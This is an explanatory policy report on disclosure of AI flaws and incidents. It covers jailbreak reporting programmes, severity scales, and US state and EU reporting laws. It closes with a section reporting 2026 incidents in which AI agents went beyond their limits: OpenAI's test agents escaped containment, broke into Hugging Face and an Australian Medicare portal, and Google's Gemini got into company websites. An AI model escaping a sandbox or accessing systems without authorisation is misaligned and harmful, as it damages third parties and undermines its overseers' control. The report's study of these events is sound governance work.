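Cattell and colleagues concentrate on disputes about whether a flaw is real. Their *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure* would have the developer state in the *model card*, its document describing the model, what the model is for and which faults the developer does not plan to fix. A reporter then submits examples of behaviour that contradicts the card. The developer can accept the report, ask for more data or reject it, and the reporter can appeal a rejection to an independent panel.

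The panel could examine confidential evidence that the developer would not show the reporter. Suppose a reporter submits 50 images as proof that an image generator is biased, and the developer replies that the images are unrepresentative. The panel could check the developer's figures and settle the dispute without a public fight. Once the panel or the developer accepts that a flaw is real, automatic tests would check for it in later versions.

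A developer could try to avoid reports by promising very little in its model card. Cattell and colleagues partly prevent this with a "common use" rule, which covers any use that enough people have adopted, even if the developer didn't intend it. The panel could also recommend publishing a harmful problem that the card doesn't cover. Cattell and colleagues planned to test the process in 2024 at DEF CON, a large hacker conference.

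The panel would decide whether a flaw counts, but someone also has to decide when the public hears about it. Longpre and Appel, who summarise a 2025 paper by 34 authors, propose a Disclosure Coordination Center for this. Researchers would send it a standard report that describes the flaw, how to reproduce it and, where relevant, how often it occurs. The centre would pass the report to everyone who might need to act, from suppliers of training data to makers of apps, and to the public after a delay. It would set the delay for sensitive flaws and help handle developers' requests for more time. This would give an independent body some of the power that Project Zero has over software vendors. Longpre and Appel also ask developers not to sue researchers who follow the rules, because ordinary terms of service can forbid the testing that uncovers flaws.

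### Getting one report to everyone

In 2026, someone reporting an AI flaw or incident still had to find each recipient separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. Only three let people report anonymously. Eight coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report, and nine allowed public disclosure. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields.

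Only two of the forms, from CERT/CC and Google, asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to. Recipients told the researchers that they needed this information to decide what to handle first. The researchers also found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even those whose models probably had the same flaw. They judge flaw reporting for AI to be "decades behind" that for software.

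The paper's own system, also called FLARE-AI, creates one report that the reporter can send to many recipients. The reporter first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even sending the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, it shows further questions that suit the case, of which only six are compulsory, and suggests recipients. The reporter can then send them the report or just download it.

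FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports, so it avoids creating the sort of target that worried critics of the EU's reporting rules. But a jailbreak sent to a dozen organisations could still leak from any of them. The system also leaves the timing of publication to the people involved, and it does not file reports with regulators. It delivers reports, but somebody else would have to set the embargo, settle disputes and make sure the developers respond.

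### Jailbreak programmes in 2026

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had programmes specifically for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for security flaws, though SpaceXAI gave an email address for reporting them. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address in October 2025 with evidence that a jailbreak had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

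Anthropic treated two kinds of jailbreak very differently:

| | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks, for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Researchers accepted into the programme | Anyone |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Required | Not required |
| Publication | Only with Anthropic's express consent, even after a fix | Allowed after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
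| Telling other affected developers | Unclear | Allowed |
| Reward | A bounty | None |

OpenAI's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks also required researchers to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A researcher who refused to sign had no safe way to report to either company. One who signed might be unable to warn a government or another developer whose model had the same weakness.

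Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between Anthropic's two programmes better than the severity of the risk does. The timing supports them, since Anthropic opened the cyber programme just after the government's action against Fable 5, when it badly needed to show that it could handle reports. But Shevlane and Dafoe's argument partly justifies the difference. Maintainers can patch the software that a cyber jailbreak might help someone attack, while a recipe for a weapon stays dangerous after the developer blocks the prompt that produced it.

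This justifies lasting secrecy for the recipe, and perhaps for the exact prompt, but not hiding the jailbreak's existence from governments and other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an agreement under which researchers would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could tell governments and other affected developers privately, and could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. Both test models for jailbreaks and would benefit from easier publication, but their proposal would still keep the most dangerous material private.

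They also point to a legal reason for developers to discourage reports. If a model later helps someone cause harm, a written warning could help the victims prove the developer was negligent. A developer that never acknowledges a report leaves less evidence. Rules that protect only the reporter would not remove this incentive, so the law might also need to require developers to reply.

### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is?

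Developers usually grade the reports they receive, often by unpublished criteria, and a low grade makes their safeguards look better. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers. Even so, he reports that companies dispute its severity assessments and decide for themselves when to improve their safeguards.

After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from 0 (information only) to 4 (critical). A jailbreak scores higher if it takes an attacker further beyond existing tools, works for more kinds of attack, needs less effort to use, or is easier for others to find. Reviewers may raise the resulting grade but not lower it. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar system for the whole industry (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

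Under the draft, a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new scores zero, whatever else is true of it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

Amazon's finding would probably have scored very low on the scale. When Anthropic repeated the work, several less capable models identified the same flaws, and every model it tried, including one of its smallest, could write the same exploit code. The company's tests suggest that the government shut down Fable 5 over something attackers could already do. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check its results.

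Grading a jailbreak by what it adds to existing tools makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it is a poor guide to the overall danger. As models improve, a given jailbreak adds less to what attackers can already do, so its grade falls even as attackers become more capable. A regulator that saw only the grades could wrongly conclude that the danger was falling, so it would also need the capability findings.

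### Early access for defenders

When no patch exists for a capability, a developer can give it to defenders before attackers get it. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for roughly 50 partner organisations. Anthropic announced the model publicly, so in O'Brien and colleagues' terms it relied on denying attackers access rather than keeping them unaware.

Sharing a hosted model is safer in one respect than sharing a report, which people can copy and pass on. The model stays on computers that the developer or its partners control, and the developer can monitor its use and cut off users. The partners' discoveries can still leak, however.

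Two years earlier, O'Brien and colleagues had imagined a nearly identical scenario, in which a developer finds during training that its model can attack critical infrastructure and tells the government clearinghouse. CISA verifies the result, and federal agencies use the model to find and repair flaws across several industries. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve very little.

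Events went less smoothly in 2026 than in the scenario, where CISA has a central role. Anthropic chose the partners itself, and CISA at first had no access. By October the partners had found many flaws, but Anthropic (2026) said the programme had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Finding flaws had become much faster than repairing them, and by November maintainers had patched only a small share.

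The head start may also have been shorter than a year. In June about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to restore Fable 5, according to *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026). They argued that the ban took a tool away from defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI supplied a substitute, GLM-5.2. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards, so a substitute for it might not match Mythos Preview. But restricting an American model protects defenders only while attackers lack a good alternative. In November Anthropic shortened its deadlines for publishing software flaws from 90 days to 30 for serious ones and 45 for the rest, as it announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

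Anthropic has widened access gradually. In June it released Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to everyone, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three levels of access it opened in October to security professionals who pass its checks. The checks are necessary because breaking into a system to test it looks much like a real attack. But they favour people who can document their identity and employer, which may exclude an unpaid maintainer or a small firm in a country that Anthropic knows little about.

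Governments can exclude people too. On 26 June, US officials restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, while foreign partners had to wait. Foreign hospitals and power companies run much of the same software, and attackers can reach them just as easily.

Some defenders could not make much use of access. Anthropic acknowledges that open-source maintainers and the operators of critical infrastructure are badly short of resources. Its October programme offers open-source projects free scans and proposed repairs, and sends engineers to help protect systems such as power grids and water supplies. This is closer to what those defenders need than access alone, but one company still chooses whom to help.

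People outside the group of partners benefit when a partner repairs software that everyone uses. They benefit much less if they depend on old or custom-built systems that no partner has examined. A water company with such a system could disconnect it from the internet or replace it sooner, but only if it knew that attacks were about to become easier. Anthropic's public announcement in April gave such companies that warning without releasing the model.

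## What must AI developers report to governments, and what must they publish?

Securities filings leave out harms that don't cost the developer money, and coordinated disclosure is mostly voluntary. Legislators have therefore begun to write disclosure rules specifically for frontier AI, with duties that depend on how dangerous a model could be. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, and the EU's AI Act covers largely the same companies in Europe. Each law requires developers to publish some documents about AI risk and to send other reports only to officials.

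The three state laws share most of their definitions. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The laws address *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to causing more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

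### What California makes public

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires every large frontier developer to publish a *frontier AI framework* on its website. The framework explains how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what protections it applies when they do, how it uses outside assessors, how it guards unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

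Kodama and Chen (2026) point out in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for developers' staff, that a large developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it fails to follow its own framework. The fines make the published promises worth reading, but they also give companies a reason to promise little.

Under SB 53, frontier developers must publish a *transparency report* before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. The report must list basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The law makes capability findings public through this report, but only in summary and only when the model comes out.

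"Deploy" means making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A model kept within the company therefore doesn't require a transparency report. Giving a model to 50 partner organisations to use in their own work would seem to require one, but giving it to outside testers to evaluate would not.

### What California keeps private

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

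The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

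This list is short. Under the first heading, a developer need not report the theft of model weights until someone is hurt, even if the model is the most capable in the world. Near misses are not covered unless the model's deception brings them under the last heading, and a dangerous test result does not count as an incident.

The reports can also be brief. On the state's form, a developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and indicates whether the event involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. The Office might therefore receive only a paragraph about a serious failure, with no explanation of its cause.

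Large developers must separately send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Only officials with a specific need to know may read them. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but an amendment replaced publication with confidential summaries, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The amendment removed what would have been the public's main source of legally required information about models that companies use only internally.

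Employees who manage these risks can also report them privately. SB 53 protects employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, if they reasonably believe that their employer has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It gives no similar protection to those who tell a newspaper.

Incident reports, internal-use assessments and these employee reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, under which people can request state documents. The legislature reasoned that such reports "may contain information that could threaten public safety" or hinder the response to an incident. But the exemption covers every report, including those that contain no such information.

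The Office and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, so even legislators may receive redacted versions (CalMatters, 2025). The law contains no provision for passing a report to another developer whose model might fail in the same way, or to a business that relies on the faulty model.

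From 1 January 2027, the Office must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report goes to the legislature and the governor, and the law does not exempt it from records requests. Until then, SB 53 gives outsiders no way to learn even how many incidents developers have reported.

### Trust, and how much verification?

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains the reasoning behind this arrangement. Governments face an "evidence dilemma" because rules made too early may entrench bad policy, while rules made too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. It relies on companies, which have most of the technical expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and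 on government bodies to verify what the companies say.

SB 53 relies mostly on what developers disclose and gives the state few explicit ways to verify it. The Office must review the incident reports it receives, but the law doesn't expressly let it test a model, demand further documents or read text that a developer has redacted. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the final law does not.

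Singer and colleagues regard the law as a critical first step, but say California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI systems and to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat sorting incident reports by urgency as an open question. Contributors and advisers to their analysis have since joined the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI.

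### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both laws copy California's requirements to publish frameworks and transparency reports, as well as its definition of a critical safety incident, but they give developers much less time to report an incident.

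The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) says a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of deciding that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't extend the deadline by putting off that decision, as a listed company partly can when it judges whether a cyberattack is material. The report goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers.

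The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also requires developers to report an incident to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred. New York and Illinois both keep California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger. From January, a developer operating in all three states will have three days to report other incidents to New York and Illinois, but 15 days to report them to California, where much of the industry has its headquarters.

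New York exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from its public-records law, and a report stays exempt if the office passes it to another government body. A New York State Senate announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, says the Act "expands access to critical safety incident reports", but the Act's text expands access only for governments. Illinois exempts the same documents, along with employees' reports, auditors' working papers and any unredacted audit report that the state holds.

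Those audits are the main thing Illinois adds. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed its framework and the law's other publication rules. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no notes.

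Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the state the same redacted copy, and officials who ask for access to the report are entitled only to that version. A private auditor can therefore read material about public safety that Illinois's emergency agency may not.

Each state will produce an anonymised annual report, New York from January 2028 and Illinois by January 2029. In all three states, every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to do so. New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

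### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with *systemic risk*. According to Kodama and Chen, a model falls into this category at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. Providers must report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities "without undue delay".

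The Act itself doesn't turn that phrase into a number of days. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for makers of general-purpose AI, does. The time allowed depends on the harm and starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out of secure storage
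- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

A company must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved, even if the model was only an indirect cause. It can miss these deadlines only in exceptional circumstances.

The Code's categories cover more than California's. A company must report a stolen model, or one that copies itself out of the company's systems, even if nobody has been harmed yet. But the Code's deadlines depend on what has already happened, while the American 24-hour rule depends on what might happen next. If a model had contributed to one death and threatened more, the Code would still allow ten days to report, although the company would have to explain why waiting that long was not undue delay.

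The first report covers when the incident happened, who was harmed, the chain of events, which model was involved, and what the company has done about it. If the incident is unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. Its final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident and must analyse the root cause, including the inputs people gave the model and how its safeguards failed. It must also describe any related patterns, such as a run of near misses. The final report would help other developers far more than California's short statement would, but it would also help anyone hoping to repeat the incident.

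Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to keep what they learn confidential, and particularly to protect trade secrets, source code, and public and national security. The Code has no procedure for publishing an incident report later. To encourage candour, the Commission has also said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, says it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

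The EU asks for more information before a model's release than the American states do. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a company following the Code must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before putting a model on the market. The report describes the model, the company's risk assessment and the protections the company has applied. The AI Office can also ask for detailed accounts of the model's design and test results. European officials can therefore learn about a capability finding before the public does, while the American states generally receive information about a model intended for release no earlier than the public does.

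The EU requires less disclosure to the public. A company publishes a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It needn't publish a summary if the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, certain existing ones. In California, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments whenever it deploys a new model.

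The Code is a voluntary way to comply with Article 55, which is binding. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the safety chapter, and report that Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

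### Federal steps in the United States

There is no federal equivalent of the state laws. The federal government's steps in 2026 were a clearinghouse under a June executive order, the Accord on Super Intelligence in September, and a demand in October for immediate disclosure. There are also voluntary practices for handling incidents, but none of these measures is an act of Congress. An executive order directs federal agencies and can impose duties on a private company only where a statute already gives the president that power. An accord, a demand or a voluntary practice may put heavy pressure on a company, but ignoring it brings a legal penalty only if another law or a contract provides one.

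State law could nevertheless make a federal standard enforceable, even if that standard is only non-binding guidance. California and New York both let their agencies designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as the state's own. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and it breaks state law if it fails to do so.

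This would also change who hears about an incident. A federal standard can qualify in California even if it doesn't require developers to report to the state, so the Office of Emergency Services might stop receiving reports from companies that switched. New York avoids this by requiring developers to send its office a copy of whatever they send to federal authorities. In Illinois, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a federal standard must also match the state's requirements for risk assessment and independent audits.

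### The duties side by side

| Information | Recipient | Deadline | Public? | What ends confidentiality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California:** safety framework | Everyone | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | Yes, with redactions | Nothing, for the redacted parts |
| **California:** transparency report | Everyone | By the time of deployment | Yes, with redactions | Nothing, for the redacted parts |
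| **California:** critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services; another authority if urgent | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | No | Nothing; anonymised report from 1 January 2027 |
| **California:** summary of internal-use risks | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or the developer's own reasonable schedule | No | Nothing |
| **New York, from 2027:** framework and transparency report | Everyone | As in California | Yes, with redactions | Nothing, for the redacted parts |
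| **New York, from 2027:** critical safety incident | Office in the Department of Financial Services; another authority if urgent | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | No | Nothing yet; anonymised report from 1 January 2028 |
| **New York, from 2027:** summary of internal-use risks | The same office | Every three months, or an agreed schedule | No | Nothing yet |
| **Illinois:** framework (from 2028) and transparency report (from 2027) | Everyone | As in California | Yes, with redactions | Nothing, for the redacted parts |
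| **Illinois, from 2027:** critical safety incident | Emergency agency and attorney general; another authority if urgent | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | No | Nothing; anonymised report by 1 January 2029 |
| **Illinois, from 2027:** summary of internal-use risks | Emergency agency | Every three months, or an agreed schedule | No | Nothing |
| **Illinois, from 2028:** audit report | Everyone | 30 days after the developer receives it | Yes, with redactions | Nothing, for the redacted parts |
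| **EU:** serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | No | Nothing |
| **EU:** Model Report, under the Code | AI Office | Before the model goes on the market | A summary, where necessary | Nothing, for the rest |
| **US federal:** disclosure under the October 2026 demand | No statutory rule | Immediately | No statutory rule | No statutory rule |

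The AI laws set firm deadlines for reporting an incident to the government but none for telling anyone else. None of them specifies a date or event that would make an individual incident report public, so a report stays confidential even after the developer has fixed the fault, the details have leaked, or the model has gone out of use. By contrast, confidential treatment at the SEC has an expiry date, and a software embargo ends with a fix or a deadline.

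An exemption from a public records law usually lets an agency refuse a request for a report without forbidding the agency to publish it, and the state laws don't stop a developer from publishing its own report. But this leaves the decision to an agency that has no duty to publish and a developer that may have good reason not to.

New York comes closest to having a trigger for publication. Its Act lets the new office consider additional publication requirements, and gives information after a critical safety incident as an example. The office could use this power to require a public account once an incident is over, but the Act does not oblige it to.

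### How redaction works

All three state laws also let developers redact the documents they publish where "necessary" to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects. It must keep the redacted text for five years.

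Suppose a framework explained how a filter decides that a question about viruses is dangerous. The developer could disclose that the filter exists and give its overall error rate, but remove the exact score at which it blocks an answer and state that publishing the score would help people evade the filter. Readers would then know what kind of fact was missing and why, which is more than they learn from the standard notice on a redacted SEC exhibit.

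The SEC, though, can obtain the full exhibit whenever it asks. The state AI laws give officials no comparable right to read what a developer has removed from its framework or transparency report. The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have let the attorney general read the unredacted safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final text drops that right. An attorney general who sues a developer may be able to obtain the removed passages through the court, but needs some grounds for suspicion first.

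Illinois's auditors will be able to compare the two versions, and the redaction rule is among those they check. They may catch a company that removes an embarrassing result and cites security as the reason. They are less well placed to decide whether something is legally a trade secret, because that often takes evidence and argument from both sides.

### The trade-secret objection

Trade secrecy is the hardest of the permitted grounds for redaction to justify when lives are at stake. Hattingh (2025) argued against it in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* while the state bills were still under debate. Almost anything can be a trade secret if the company keeps it private and it is commercially valuable because competitors don't know it. This could include a testing method, the knowledge that some approach fails, or even the fact that a model has gained a particular ability.

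A redaction can therefore be legal and still hide what readers most need. Hattingh imagines a developer with a new and very efficient safety test that a competitor could copy from the basic idea alone. The developer could remove the whole procedure from its framework, and nobody outside the company could judge whether the test worked. Companies may also stretch the category to cover facts they want to hide for other reasons. Courts usually decide what qualifies only when somebody sues, and until then the company decides.

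Hattingh also worries that the exemption could make stricter laws harder to pass later. American law treats trade secrets as property, and the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. Whether forced publication counts as a *taking* depends largely on whether the owner had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the secret was safe.

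The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, about pesticide data that the chemical company Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Supreme Court held that publishing the data would be a taking if the government had promised secrecy when it received them. The Court allowed publication of data that Monsanto submitted after a change in the law ended that promise. In 2002 a federal appeals court went further, in a case about a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products. The court found that Philip Morris could reasonably expect secrecy, although nobody had promised it, because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret. Hattingh fears that AI companies will one day cite today's exemptions in the same way.

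Hattingh proposes two changes. First, developers should not be able to cite trade secrecy to redact information that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk or the precautions against it, though they could still redact it for public safety or national security. Second, developers should have to submit their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the company's side and considering other ways to disclose the information. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking already let governments contest trade-secret claims, and a California statute on public resources denies trade-secret protection to certain health and safety data.

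Existing laws partly address the worry about hidden facts. They permit only *necessary* redactions, require large developers to summarise the results of their risk assessments, and forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that used redactions to make a dangerous model look safe could break all of these rules. As Hattingh accepts, companies also have a legitimate interest in redacting some details, because developers might invest less in designing safety tests if competitors could copy every new one. But the attorney general can hardly enforce the limit on redactions without seeing the missing text. The Illinois audits may help from 2028, but California and New York have nothing similar.

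The constitutional worry seems weaker for information that companies have not yet produced. Under *Monsanto*, a legislature can change the rules for future submissions if it does so openly. Frontier models are replaced quickly, so a stricter law would soon cover the ones that mattered most. If a court found a taking, the state could publish the information and pay compensation, although the value of an AI company's secrets might make that very expensive. New York has already warned developers that it may ask them to publish more, which should make it harder for them to claim that they expected permanent secrecy.

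The objection is much stronger for reports that governments have already received. A developer that files an incident report with California this year does so under a law that exempts the report from public release and sets no end date for the exemption. If the legislature decided in 2030 to release the early reports, any trade secrets in them would closely resemble the data that Monsanto submitted under a promise of confidentiality. Writing a release date into the law before a report is filed would avoid that problem, because the developer would know from the start how long the report would stay secret.

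## Who was told, and when, after the AI incidents of 2026?

The public learned about the best-known AI incidents of 2026 from outside researchers, developers, companies that AI agents had attacked, and government testers, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. None of these incidents became public through a reporting law. Six incidents have enough known dates for at least a partial comparison. Two involved OpenAI's models, one Google's, and three Anthropic's, including one during a test run by the British government.

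### Hugging Face found the attack first

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's technical report dates their escape to 8 July and their break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to 11–13 July. Hugging Face stopped the intruder itself and announced the attack on 16 July, apparently without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

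On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate one of their tests. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. They asked Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its own agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, write that OpenAI waited five days after Hugging Face's announcement to confirm the incident. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI had known about its own role for only a day, but it had missed earlier signs. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July staff found that agents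 had taken control of a tool that supplies software packages to the test machines. They took it offline, added protections and restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI concedes that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI told one outsider quickly. On 6 July, the day after discovering the takeover, it told JFrog about the flaw the agents had used in JFrog's tool. Computer security has an established process for reporting flaws. OpenAI had no comparable standard for telling outsiders what its agents had done, and later said it was "past time" to define one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

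### The Medicare portal

An earlier break-in took much longer to become public. In June, OpenAI asked an internal model to find how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it got into non-public parts of the Medicare statistics service belonging to the agency Services Australia. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

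OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only because it reviewed earlier tests after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the Australian government released to parliament, to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI told Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for security tips from the public.

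Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the email on 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, after a weekend. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber defence agency, that day but did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the breach.

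Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September. Government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. The last 13 days of secrecy were therefore partly the government's choice, although nothing stopped OpenAI from publishing. Albanese complained about the delay and the use of a general inbox. The delay was 83 days in Australian time, but press accounts put it at 84, apparently because they combined the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email.

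The activity also affected systems at two state bodies, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department. OpenAI decided that its agents' activity at a fourth body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, was not serious enough to meet its own criterion for disclosure, because the activity "seemed consistent with public access".

### Google and Anthropic

Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three companies' websites in May while an outside security firm, Irregular, was testing the model's hacking skills. According to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), the test was apparently set up wrongly, which let the model onto the open web. Google says Gemini mistook the sites for part of the exercise and stopped each time.

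Google disclosed nothing about the break-ins until the Wall Street Journal asked. The story came out around 19 September, at least 110 days after they happened. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that by then Google was one of the few developers that had not disclosed a lapse of this kind. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) puts the company's delay at nearly two months, which fits these dates only if Google learned of the break-ins in late July.

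Google stayed silent because it did not consider the episode an example of misalignment, meaning a model pursuing something its developer does not want. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, a Google vice president, saying the model "acted appropriately". That may be a fair judgement of the model, but it doesn't affect whether the three companies needed to know that someone could guess their passwords.

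Google kept quiet about its incident because the incident was not misalignment. OpenAI seems to have kept quiet for nearly the opposite reason about another incident, in which its agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a disused German wiki. The Next Web reports that OpenAI had treated this as misalignment similar to cases it had already shared, whereas it had handled the Hugging Face incident as an ordinary security matter.

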